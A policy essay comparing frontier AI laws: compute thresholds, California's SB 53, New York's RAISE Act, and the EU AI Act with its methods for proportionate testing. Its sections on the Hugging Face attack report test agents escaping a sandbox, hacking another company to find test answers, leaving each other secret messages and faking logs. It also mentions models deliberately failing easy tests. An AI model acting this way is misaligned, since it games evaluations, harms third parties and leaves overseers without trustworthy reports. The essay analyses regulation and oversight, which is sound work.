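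Training has become more efficient. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* cites a historical rate of efficiency doubling every 16 months. If that rate held, a model that needed 10^26 operations when Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025 would need half as many by January 2027 and a quarter by May 2028. Developers can also save compute by fine-tuning someone else's model, which typically takes less than 1% of the compute of the original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

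People who call for an "updated" threshold need to say whether it should rise or fall. It must rise to keep covering only the few largest models, but it must fall to keep covering every model above a given level of danger, and it will then cover more developers every year. A legislature has to decide whether it is worried about the most advanced models, whose dangers are new, or about a particular ability, which stays dangerous after more advanced models appear.

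Computation at the time of use is harder to deal with. In September 2024, the month of the veto, OpenAI introduced o1, a model trained to work through a problem at length before it answers. Such a model does better on many tasks when given more time, but the extra computation doesn't count as training. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, gives the example of an ability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10^24 in one that samples many answers or reasons for longer. On these illustrative numbers, a model could have the ability and still fall well below even the EU threshold. Legislators can't simply add this computation to the training total, because it depends on who is running the model and what they ask. Ansari would still keep training compute as a first filter.

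Two OpenAI models show how a compute threshold can cover too much or too little. Epoch AI's estimates put GPT-4 above the EU threshold of 10^25 operations, but by early 2025 it was far behind the frontier, and Grok-3 had used some 22 times as much compute. A small firm that repeated GPT-4's training then would have built an unremarkable model, but the EU's presumption would have covered it. OpenAI's o3-mini, released in early 2025, matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and in coding, which matters a good deal for cyberattacks. Yet Epoch AI thinks the mini models were probably below the threshold, so the presumption would have missed it.

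No other compute threshold would have correctly covered o3-mini and exempted GPT-4, since o3-mini probably took less compute. California's threshold exempts GPT-4 but misses o3-mini by a wider margin. If OpenAI used a larger model to produce training data for o3-mini, counting that computation might help by raising o3-mini's total. Otherwise the law needs another way to cover such models, like the EU's power to designate a model for its capabilities, and officials who notice the model in time.

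A threshold can also adjust automatically. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) treats a model as frontier if its performance is within 12 months of the best available, while acknowledging the problems with any single cut-off. This definition would have covered o3-mini and dropped GPT-4 without a change to the statute. The drawback is that developers would be less certain whether the law covered them, because their status would depend on what rivals had released and which tests the regulator used to compare models.

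### Regulating the developer instead of the model

Ball, a policy analyst who later joined the White House science office, and Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor, would base coverage on the company rather than on individual models. OpenAI, for example, would have been covered whether or not o3-mini was. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. A covered company would answer for all its risky activities, including models that fall below any compute threshold.

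Regulating AI developers as institutions, rather than regulating each model, follows the example of finance. American law regulates many banks and insurers this way because their products change quickly and a failure anywhere in the firm can suddenly make a safe product dangerous. But it regulates medicines individually, because a pill doesn't change after it leaves the factory. Ball and Ramakrishnan think frontier AI is more like banking, and their view is supported by the fact that developers keep altering their models after release.

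Some dangers don't come from any single model. A foreign government might steal a training method and use it to build its own models, or a badly vetted employee might sabotage a laboratory's safety systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan also imagine a developer that has both a highly capable agent without dangerous knowledge of biology and a much weaker model with that knowledge. Each might pass its own assessment, but together they could be a serious threat.

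The approach also avoids having to define a new model, which a law would need to do if every new model triggered a report. That definition would be hard to write because developers fine-tune, combine and adjust models all the time. A covered company could instead report at fixed intervals on any dangerous abilities it had found, with an extra report whenever it made a decision likely to add substantial risk.

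The three state laws combine the two approaches. Training one large enough model brings a developer under the law, and the developer's revenue then determines how much it must do. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider it a sensible intermediate step to pair a compute trigger with duties that cover the whole company, though this keeps some of the weaknesses of measuring compute.

A developer could try to stay under a spending threshold by dividing its research among several subsidiaries, but courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one. Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten American firms at the frontier, so a regulator would probably notice such a split.

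Small firms are a more serious problem. A company that spends $20 million fine-tuning an existing model on virology data would be far below the $1 billion threshold, whatever its product could do. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* considered generic company-level thresholds undesirable in general. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach would not be enough if dangerous abilities spread well beyond the leading companies, and they admit they have no very good answer for the models left out. They argue that the largest developers would still create new risks and need a law of their own. That is a good reason to regulate those developers, but it doesn't address Newsom's worry about small models.

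Openly released weights widen the gap. GLM-5.3, the open-weight model that Epoch AI placed six to seven months behind the closed ones in cyber capability, comes from the Chinese company Z.ai. Crowell & Moring point out that the state laws cover any developer whose frontier models are accessible to the states' residents. But an American state would struggle to enforce an order against a company in China, and even a developer that obeys the law can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. For a world in which such models are truly dangerous, Ball and Ramakrishnan recommend spending heavily to make critical infrastructure harder to attack. They are wary of controls on who may possess a model, because these would threaten personal liberty and might well fail without close cooperation between governments.

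## Safety plans that developers write for themselves

SB 53 and the state laws modelled on it mostly require developers to write a safety plan and follow it. Scholars call this management-based regulation. The government requires a firm to assess its own risks, write a plan to control them and carry the plan out, but largely lets the firm choose the precautions. This approach fits awkwardly into the contrast between rules and principles because the content is settled before anyone acts, as with a rule, but the firm settles it rather than the government.

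### Why a regulator might not write the plan itself

In *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025), the legal scholar Cary Coglianese and the computer scientist Colton Crum make the case for regulating AI in this way. They use "guardrail" for a fixed requirement that prescribes how a firm must build a technology or sets a level of performance it must reach. A "leash" is a duty to monitor the technology and restrain it when necessary, which leaves it some room to move.

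They argue that regulators have to generalise. An agency can prescribe a design or a safety test if the products it regulates are alike, stay alike and cause harm in ways that people understand. AI systems differ in purpose, internal structure and training data, and developers keep changing them. A failure may come from the hardware, software, data or training. Regulators also know less about all this than developers do. For example, a law might forbid developers to use any data about race. A model could still learn to discriminate by postcode, which often correlates with race, and the ban might stop its developer from checking whether it had.

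Performance tests have a similar problem, because a general-purpose model has no single job to test. By contrast, the same test works for a car's AI-assisted brakes as for any other brakes, because their purpose is clear.

Coglianese and Crum write about AI as a whole, including self-driving cars, social media feeds and film recommendations. Frontier models are much more alike than these systems, and laws on catastrophic risk cover a short list of disasters, so the argument from variety is weaker here than for AI law in general. The argument from regulators' ignorance is probably stronger, since a frontier developer has the model, the test results and many of the people who can interpret them.

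Coglianese and Crum think a regulator could use a fixed rule to require an obviously good practice, such as giving a helpline number to a user who asks a chatbot about self-harm. They would also regulate some firms more strictly than others. A developer whose earlier systems caused trouble might have to monitor its models more often, disclose more test results or get the regulator's approval for its plan. They cite encouraging results from pollution control and food safety, but warn that success is never guaranteed.

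### The planning cycle

Under management-based regulation, a firm lists the ways its system could do harm, chooses procedures to prevent them and writes everything down. It then follows the procedures, checks whether they work and revises them. The written record gives a regulator or auditor something to inspect, and the revisions keep the plan current as the system changes.

Coglianese and Crum illustrate this with a 2018 accident in Arizona, in which a self-driving car killed a woman crossing the road at night. The system detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but could not classify her, and the human supervisor was allegedly watching television on a phone. A regulator or outside auditor reviewing the company's plan might have suggested more testing at night. The need for it is easier to see in hindsight, but the cycle should catch this kind of mistake because the company could have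 foreseen the danger if it had looked for it.

Frontier developers also set capability thresholds. Anthropic modeled its Responsible Scaling Policy on laboratory biosafety levels, with a set of safeguards for each level. The company promised to pause if a model reached the threshold for the next level before that level's safeguards were ready.

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under the third level of its safety policy, with stronger protection against theft of the weights and closer screening for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It did so as a precaution, because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for that level, though it had not confirmed this. The policy left the decision to Anthropic.

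### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and made much of this cycle compulsory. According to the text archived by AGORA, a large developer must publish a framework that describes its approach to ten subjects. These include how it sets capability thresholds, applies safeguards, reviews them before release, uses outside assessors and protects unreleased weights. The framework must also cover the risks of using frontier models inside the company, such as a model getting round its oversight mechanisms.

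| Duty | Who bears it | What the statute fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Large developers | The ten subjects | The thresholds, tests and safeguards |
| Follow the framework | Large developers | A penalty for any breach | How much the developer promises |
| Review the framework | Large developers | A review every year, and 30 days to publish a material change with a justification | Which changes are material |
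| Publish a transparency report | All frontier developers, with more from large ones | The deadline (release day) and a list of contents | How detailed the summaries are |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Large developers | One every three months, by default | Another "reasonable" schedule, if the developer prefers |
| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Whether a risk is imminent |
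| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers | An exception for reasonable statements made in good faith | What is misleading or reasonable |

The deadlines and the lists of required contents are rules, while the ban on misleading statements is a principle, because a court has to decide afterwards whether a statement misled people. Developers must have a framework that covers the subjects set by a rule, but they have almost complete freedom over what to write about those subjects. Once a developer has written its framework, the state can enforce it, so the developer's promises work much like rules.

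Developers publish the transparency report when they release a new model or substantially change an old one. Every frontier developer must state basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, give the results and state how far outside evaluators took part. It may remove trade secrets and anything whose publication would endanger security, but it must describe what it has removed and keep the full version for five years.

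The quarterly summaries go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which also receives the incident reports. The public has no right to see either. This confidentiality is reasonable where the details would help an attacker, but it prevents outsiders from checking whether the summaries contain anything useful.

The law also protects staff who work on critical safety risks if they report a serious danger or a breach of the law to the authorities. Large developers must let these employees raise concerns anonymously inside the company, and must give anyone who does so monthly updates on the investigation.

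A large developer can be fined up to $1 million for a violation, depending on the severity, and only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. For a company at the $500 million annual revenue threshold for large developers, the maximum fine is 0.2% of that revenue. Smaller frontier developers have to report incidents and publish transparency reports, but they face no fine under the penalty clause if they don't.

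### A plan, but not necessarily a good one

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described SB 53 as much narrower than SB 1047. One large difference is that SB 53 has no duty of reasonable care that a developer could breach while faithfully following a bad plan. SB 53 mentions developers "taking due care", in proportion to the foreseeable risks, only in the legislature's opening findings, which impose no duties. The binding part requires a developer to describe its approach to each subject and follow it.

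If developers can be penalized for breaking their own safety frameworks, they have a reason to promise little. Suppose one company promises that three outside teams will test every model, but manages to hire only two. Another promises to "consider outside input where appropriate" and hires nobody. The first company has broken its framework and could face a penalty, while the second has probably complied, even though it did less for safety.

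Publishing safety plans gives developers a reason to write substantive ones, because customers, journalists and rival companies can compare the plans and embarrass a developer whose plan is empty. But embarrassment works best on companies that care about looking careful, and the law can't do much about companies that don't.

In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation preferred New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act to SB 53. The version the state legislature passed required reasonable safety protocols, cybersecurity and safeguards, and prohibited companies from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. The group argued that this would give the state recourse against a company that failed to protect the public. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, also said the bill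 would bar some releases.

That ban on releasing dangerous models does not seem to have survived. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating amendments that brought it much closer to SB 53. Crowell & Moring list the enacted law's duties as transparency reports, safety frameworks, incident reports and whistleblower protection, and do not mention a ban on release. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* groups RAISE with SB 53 and several other state measures that centre on publishing and implementing safety frameworks. This evidence is indirect, but a summary would be unlikely to omit the ban, which would be the most important provision in the act.

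New York's act still differs from California's in some details, such as giving developers 72 hours instead of 15 days to report a safety incident. New York's act takes effect in January 2027, according to *United States*, a guide to the new requirements by the lawyer Jonathan Tam, so all the experience so far comes from California.

### The first year in California

Two think-tank reports in the autumn of 2026 defended California's general approach. In AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. He adds that transparency requirements hold developers to their safety commitments.

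The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), written by Scott Singer and twelve co-authors, presents California's SB 53 as a way out of a dilemma. A government may lock in bad policy if it acts too early, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if it waits. The law lets companies design their own precautions, makes them disclose evidence about the results, and is supposed to help the state check their claims. Singer and colleagues call it a critical first step, but conclude that California needs stronger arrangements for evaluating models and must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. One author has since moved to the Office of Emergency Services and another to Anthropic, both of which have a stake in the matter.

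Little is publicly known about the first year of SB 53, although the law's main purpose was to give the government better information. The first official reports on safety incidents and on whistleblowers are not due until January 2027, and they will contain only anonymous, aggregated information. At a hearing on 10 August 2026, seven months after the law took effect, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53" (Mission Local, 2026).

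### The attack that OpenAI did not have to report

That hearing concerned an attack that OpenAI had disclosed in July. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the company had been testing how well its models could hack, with the filters that normally block cyberattacks switched off. OpenAI ran the test in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only link to the outside was a service that fetched software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, because they reasoned that it might be storing the answers to the test.

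About 700 agents took part in the attack, which Hugging Face detected and stopped days before OpenAI traced it to its own test. The evaluation nonprofit METR later investigated with OpenAI's permission. It found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local.

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told the hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The statute recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

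- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk comes about and does harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Nobody died or was hurt at Hugging Face, which rules out the first and third. The second requires harm from a catastrophic risk as the law defines it, and nobody has suggested losses on that scale.

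The fourth is harder to dismiss. The law excludes only "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception of the developer. KQED read the exclusion more broadly, explaining the gap partly by saying that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, and nobody had told the agents to fake their logs, so the state could have argued that the exclusion did not apply. It could also have argued that hundreds of agents breaking into another company showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe. State officials read the law more narrowly, and a spokesperson for the office told Mission Local that it "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

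The gap therefore lay mostly in a fixed definition. The law's more flexible parts did cover the area where the failure occurred, because they required OpenAI's framework to address the internal use of its models and the possibility that they would evade oversight. But the reporting duty depended on a list that the legislature had written in advance, and that list left out a serious loss of control that injured nobody. A general duty to report any serious loss of control would have covered the attack.

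But a better rule would have covered the Hugging Face attack too. In August OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, asked California to strengthen SB 53, as Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reported. It proposed requiring developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. This wording closely describes the attack, but it might be just as poor a guide to the next incident, which is the usual problem with definitions written after the event.

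The legislature was wrong to make injury the main trigger for reporting. A law meant to warn the government about catastrophes needs to collect near misses, because they reveal a weakness before anyone dies from it. Politics contributed to the result. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that SB 53 became weaker after the technology industry lobbied against it. The final text contains two definitions of a critical safety incident. A theft of weights that damages property counts under the whistleblower protections, but the reporting rules cover a theft only if someone dies or is hurt. The broader definition would still have missed the Hugging Face attack, but it shows that the drafters had a less demanding trigger available.

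After the attack, a spokesperson for Newsom told Mission Local that the governor had signed a law "designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year, but only to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The legislature can still amend the definition of a critical safety incident, but no agency has to recommend changes to it.

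### Whether developers keep to their own plans

Anthropic's pledge to pause was probably the strongest promise in any developer's plan, but the company removed its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026. It had a serious argument for doing so, since a developer that stops alone may not make anyone safer if less careful rivals carry on. But a promise to pause matters only when keeping it would hurt the developer, and Anthropic was free to withdraw its promise before reaching that point. The withdrawal damaged its reputation. The Next Web reported in November that the organisers of a public statement calling Anthropic unsafe had cited the decision.

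SB 53 was already in force by then, but it would not have prevented the change, because the state can punish a developer for breaking a promise but not for withdrawing it first. If the pledge was part of the framework that the law requires, Anthropic had to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. If the pledge was only part of a voluntary policy, SB 53 did not require Anthropic to publish either.

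OpenAI's treatment of GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence for self-written standards. Reuters reported on 28 September that the company had shelved the model, which it had planned to release in October 2026. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks.

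A company's own standards therefore stopped a release it had planned. How much credit the standards deserve is hard to know, though. OpenAI made the decision two months after disclosing the Hugging Face attack, while California was investigating it. It also had a commercial reason to wait, since an agent that strays from its task is a poor product. The same standards might have had less effect without the attack and the investigation. The delay was also fairly short, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

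At least one developer has also been publicly accused of breaking its published framework. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework, which Crowell & Moring describe as expressly designed to match the requirements of California, New York and Illinois. According to Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI* (2026), which follows a report in Fortune, OpenAI is to rate every new model from one to three in four categories of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The ratings determine which safeguards apply. In September the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, said OpenAI had published no such ratings for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra.

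OpenAI denied breaking the law. It had assessed GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. It said the newer framework explains how its practices align with regulatory requirements. Under the older framework, it had given Astra the highest rating for cyber risk. The Midas Project replied that the older framework has no separate assessment for loss of control, the danger that the Hugging Face attack had just highlighted.

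The dispute is partly about which document SB 53 obliges OpenAI to follow. If a developer can publish one plan for regulators and make its decisions under another, the duty to comply with its own framework constrains it little. But the Midas Project could make its accusation only because OpenAI had promised something specific. Outsiders can check whether twelve ratings exist (four for each of three models), but could hardly check a promise to "assess risks appropriately". The size of any penalty is also unclear, because SB 53 does not explain how to count violations. The maximum would be $3 million if each model counted once and $12 million if each missing rating did.

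California has pursued OpenAI on other grounds. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack in September, then served a subpoena as part of a wider inquiry into the company's cybersecurity incidents. The California Department of Justice said it was also monitoring the industry's compliance with state law more broadly (*Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). In the same period, Newsom signed two bills on AI safeguards and an executive order calling for research into a "kill switch" for rogue agents, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

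Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. He said the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had chosen to test dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (IBTimes UK, 2026) describes two claims. The first alleges that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, partly by misleading people about the safety of its testing. The second alleges that the testing was a public nuisance, meaning that it threatened a considerable number of people. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

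Both claims rest on principles that are not specific to frontier models, compute or critical safety incidents, so they can cover conduct that the definition in SB 53 missed. The claims are also less certain because a court must decide what was unfair and whether the value of the testing outweighed the danger. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single it out over a challenge that every major laboratory has identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has yet ruled on the claims.

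The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the penalty would be $200,000 per defendant, a fifth of the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. More importantly, the state wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and wants a court to order changes to how the company operates. Such an order could require OpenAI to have adequate safeguards, which SB 53 does not require.

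## How much testing a regulator may demand

SB 53 lets developers choose their own tests, so California rarely has to consider whether a test is too burdensome. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them. EU officials can decide that an evaluation was inadequate, but EU law limits what they may ask for.

### Suitable, necessary and balanced

In the EU, the binding legal principle of proportionality limits how much testing a regulator may demand. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) sets out its three conditions. A measure must be suitable, meaning it serves a legitimate aim consistently and with at least a minimum of success. It must be necessary, meaning no less restrictive measure would work equally well. It must also be balanced, meaning its burden does not clearly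 outweigh its benefit.

Suppose the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, wants to know whether a model could help criminals break into banks. A chemistry exam would be unsuitable. A six-month hacking exercise would be unnecessary if a two-week one gave the same information. If the longer exercise could add only a minor detail, delaying a useful model by half a year to get it might be disproportionate.

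A developer could object on any of these grounds but would probably lose close cases, because EU law gives regulators some discretion when a decision depends on a complex technical assessment that a court could not do better in hindsight.

Proportionality also limits what developers can do. A lighter test can replace a heavier one only if it is at least as effective, so a developer can't offer a quiz in place of a realistic exercise just because the quiz is cheaper. A company with a more dangerous model also has to accept closer scrutiny, because greater risk justifies a greater burden.

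### Four duties and a code

The Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. They are heaviest for models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes above its compute threshold. A developer whose model passes the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, but it can argue that the model lacks the capabilities of the most advanced ones. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties fall away. Otherwise, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer must:

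- evaluate the model with standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level;
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay";
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

These duties are all principles. None says which tests to run or how many days count as undue delay.

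The Code of Practice supplies much of that detail. A company that does not sign it must show the Commission that it complies with the Act by other adequate means. The Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as signatories, and xAI as having signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta had not signed by July 2026, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026).

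Under the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), a developer goes through a cycle of writing a safety framework, identifying how its model could cause harm, testing the model, estimating the probability and severity of each harm, and deciding whether the risks are acceptable. The developer must always consider four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each, it must define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached, and leave a safety margin in case the tests are wrong.

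A signatory may develop, release or use a model only if it has judged the risks acceptable, a condition that SB 53 lacks. However, the signatory writes and applies the criteria for "acceptable" itself. It must justify its decision to the AI Office in a report normally due by the day of release.

The code also sets deadlines for reporting incidents. A developer has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment. Each period begins when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. A cyberattack can count even if nobody is hurt, so these categories would fit the Hugging Face attack better than California's did.

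### Relief for small firms and familiar models

A small or medium-sized firm may put less detail in its model reports than a larger one and ask the AI Office for help, and one board member can oversee risk instead of a committee. These allowances mainly reduce paperwork, and a small firm with a dangerous model still has to test it.

A developer may also release a model without an outside evaluation if it resembles one the developer has already assessed. To do so, the developer must foresee no materially different danger from the new model, find that it scores no higher on a set of light benchmarks (apart from trivial gains), and know of no other difference that would materially raise the risk. Otherwise, according to the Future of Life Institute's (2025) summary of the code, signatories need independent evaluators unless they can't secure any after reasonable efforts.

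This exemption avoids repetition, but its weakness is that a model already on the market when the code appeared in July 2025 can serve as the safe point of comparison without going through the code's full assessment. The developer only needs to know the model well and have no reasonable grounds to think it unacceptably risky.

The code also exempts from its security commitments any model less capable than one whose weights are free to download, since a thief would gain little by stealing such a model.

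### Models that never leave the company

The Act regulates models that companies place on the EU market. It excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release, as IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* points out. A laboratory could therefore train a powerful model, use it only for its own research and perhaps have none of these duties.

The extent of the gap is uncertain. The European Commission treats a model as on the market if a company uses it in internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. Under earlier answers from the European Commission (2024), when a developer builds a model into its own system, purely internal use of that system can be exempt, unless the model poses systemic risk. A developer could still argue that its model was a prototype.

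If an unreleased model caused an incident like the Hugging Face attack, its developer could argue that the Act did not yet apply. Signatories of the code accept that they should assess risks during development, which helps with models they intend to sell but not with ones they plan to use only internally. SB 53 is clearer because it requires large developers to address internal use in their frameworks.

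### What the AI Office has done so far

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on schedule on 2 August 2026, although the EU had postponed the separate rules for high-risk systems. It can request documents, run its own evaluations, order corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, while SB 53 caps them at $1 million per violation.

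So far the Office has mostly asked questions, sending its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes one set about safety, outside evaluation and the monitoring of released models. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk also had to answer questions about their additional duties.

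By late November the Commission had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their recent safety incidents. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, relays a report that the Commission asked how many there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself, and it would then have to show that its chosen test was proportionate.

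### A method for comparing tests

Nobody had a scientific method for deciding how much testing to demand. Without one, officials have to rely more on their own judgement and may ask for too much or too little. Mougan and colleagues proposed the outline of a method in *Science* in February 2026, after a series of workshops that the AI Office convened. Several of them work for the Office, which would use the method, though they wrote in a personal capacity.

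They treat the benefit of an evaluation as the information it gives about a particular risk. To be suitable, an evaluation should be realistic, sensitive, specific and rigorous. A sensitive test detects meaningful differences in ability, which it can't do if every model scores close to 100% or zero. A specific test measures something an attacker would actually need. How fully a test must meet each criterion depends on the case.

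Necessity calls for a comparison between tests. The burden of a test includes money, computation and staff time, as well as intrusions such as access to sensitive parts of a model. If e is the information a test gives and b is its burden, test A is unnecessary when some test B has

e(B) ≥ e(A) and b(B) < b(A)

Suppose three tests cost €1 million, €3 million and €4 million, and have invented information scores of 40, 60 and 55. The €4 million test is unnecessary, because the €3 million test gives more information for less money. That reasoning doesn't rule out either of the other two, because the €1 million test costs less but also gives less information.

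To choose between the remaining options, Mougan and colleagues would balance how likely and how severe the harm is, how confident anyone can be in those estimates, and how large the developer is. They would also consider whether the developer created a constraint itself. For example, a company that schedules its release for a week after training ends would have a weak argument that a month-long test takes too long.

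They suggest testing in tiers to avoid demanding too much at the start. A developer begins with tests that take little effort, such as multiple-choice questions, and moves to more realistic ones if the results are worrying or inconclusive. Testing stops when the evaluators are confident enough in their estimate of the risk. The code is similar, with light automated tests throughout development and deeper assessment when the results warrant it.

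They illustrate this with three tests of whether a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. HonestCyberEval gives the model the relevant code, in which the testers have planted flaws. It is cheap, and a model that fails is probably not dangerous in this respect, but success is only a weak sign of danger. BountyBench is closer to a security expert's real work and takes more effort to set up. CyberGym covers more flaws, of more varied kinds, but appears to cost the most to run.

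All three tests are necessary in the legal sense, because each can provide a level of information that neither of the others can provide with less burden. Necessity therefore rules out wasteful tests but gives a regulator little help in choosing between good ones. That choice depends on balance, the least developed part of the method. Mougan and colleagues concede that no single number captures how informative a test is, and that the final decision requires a value judgement. They also list two open problems: how much information a suitable test must provide, and how to tell when two tests are equally effective.

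Another weakness of tiered testing is that failure on an easy test is reassuring only if the model was trying to pass. Some models can recognise a test, and one that deliberately failed the easy tier would never reach the harder ones. The easy tier may also be pointless for frontier models. Anthropic's Mythos had already found thousands of real software flaws by mid-2026, so a regulator would learn little from asking it to find planted ones. Tiered testing is likely to save the most on weaker models.

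### A question set or a laboratory trial

Biological misuse is a harder case. A regulator could ask for a set of questions about laboratory work or for an experiment with people in a real laboratory. The code names both tests as examples.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published experiment of this kind. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet and leading AI models (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). The models had no safety classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous requests. Participants worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks that together model the construction of a virus from its genetic sequence.

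Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), though chance could explain the difference. AI users also tended to get further through the steps of each task. A later analysis pooled the tasks and estimated that people were 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task with AI. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have slightly lowered their chances or more than doubled them.

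The table compares such a trial with two existing question sets. The costs come from a METR (2026) post by a researcher who helped run the trial.

| | Question set | Laboratory trial |
|---|---|---|
| What it reveals | Whether a model can answer questions that test expert knowledge | Whether novices achieve more with AI than without it |
| Cost | About $0.4 million to create the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, then little for each new model | $1.9 million |
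| Time | Short, once the questions exist | Over a year's work for a team of four, including the eight weeks in the laboratory |
| What it misses | Whether a person can use the answers | Skilled attackers, the difficulty of getting materials, and newer models |

The question set can be suitable for a small developer's model but not for a frontier one. A low score is good evidence that a model can't help much. But by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 was already outperforming 94% of virology experts on questions in their own specialities, and a regulator would learn little from another high score about what a novice could do with the model's help.

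The trial was much more realistic, but so few people finished that it had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues also warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. The models dated from mid-2025, and many participants made limited use of them; 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image.

On necessity, a question set can't replace the trial if the regulator wants to know what novices can do in practice. But the regulator could still ask for a less burdensome trial. At roughly fifteen covered models a year, a separate $1.9 million trial for each would cost $28.5 million a year. METR's post proposes running trials about twice a year, which would cost about $3.8 million a year at the same price, and suggests that companies could pool the funding. The regulator would learn less from a shared trial, though. Hong's participants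 could switch freely between models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, so the result can't be attributed to any one company's model. Measuring the effect of a single model would require a separate group of participants for it.

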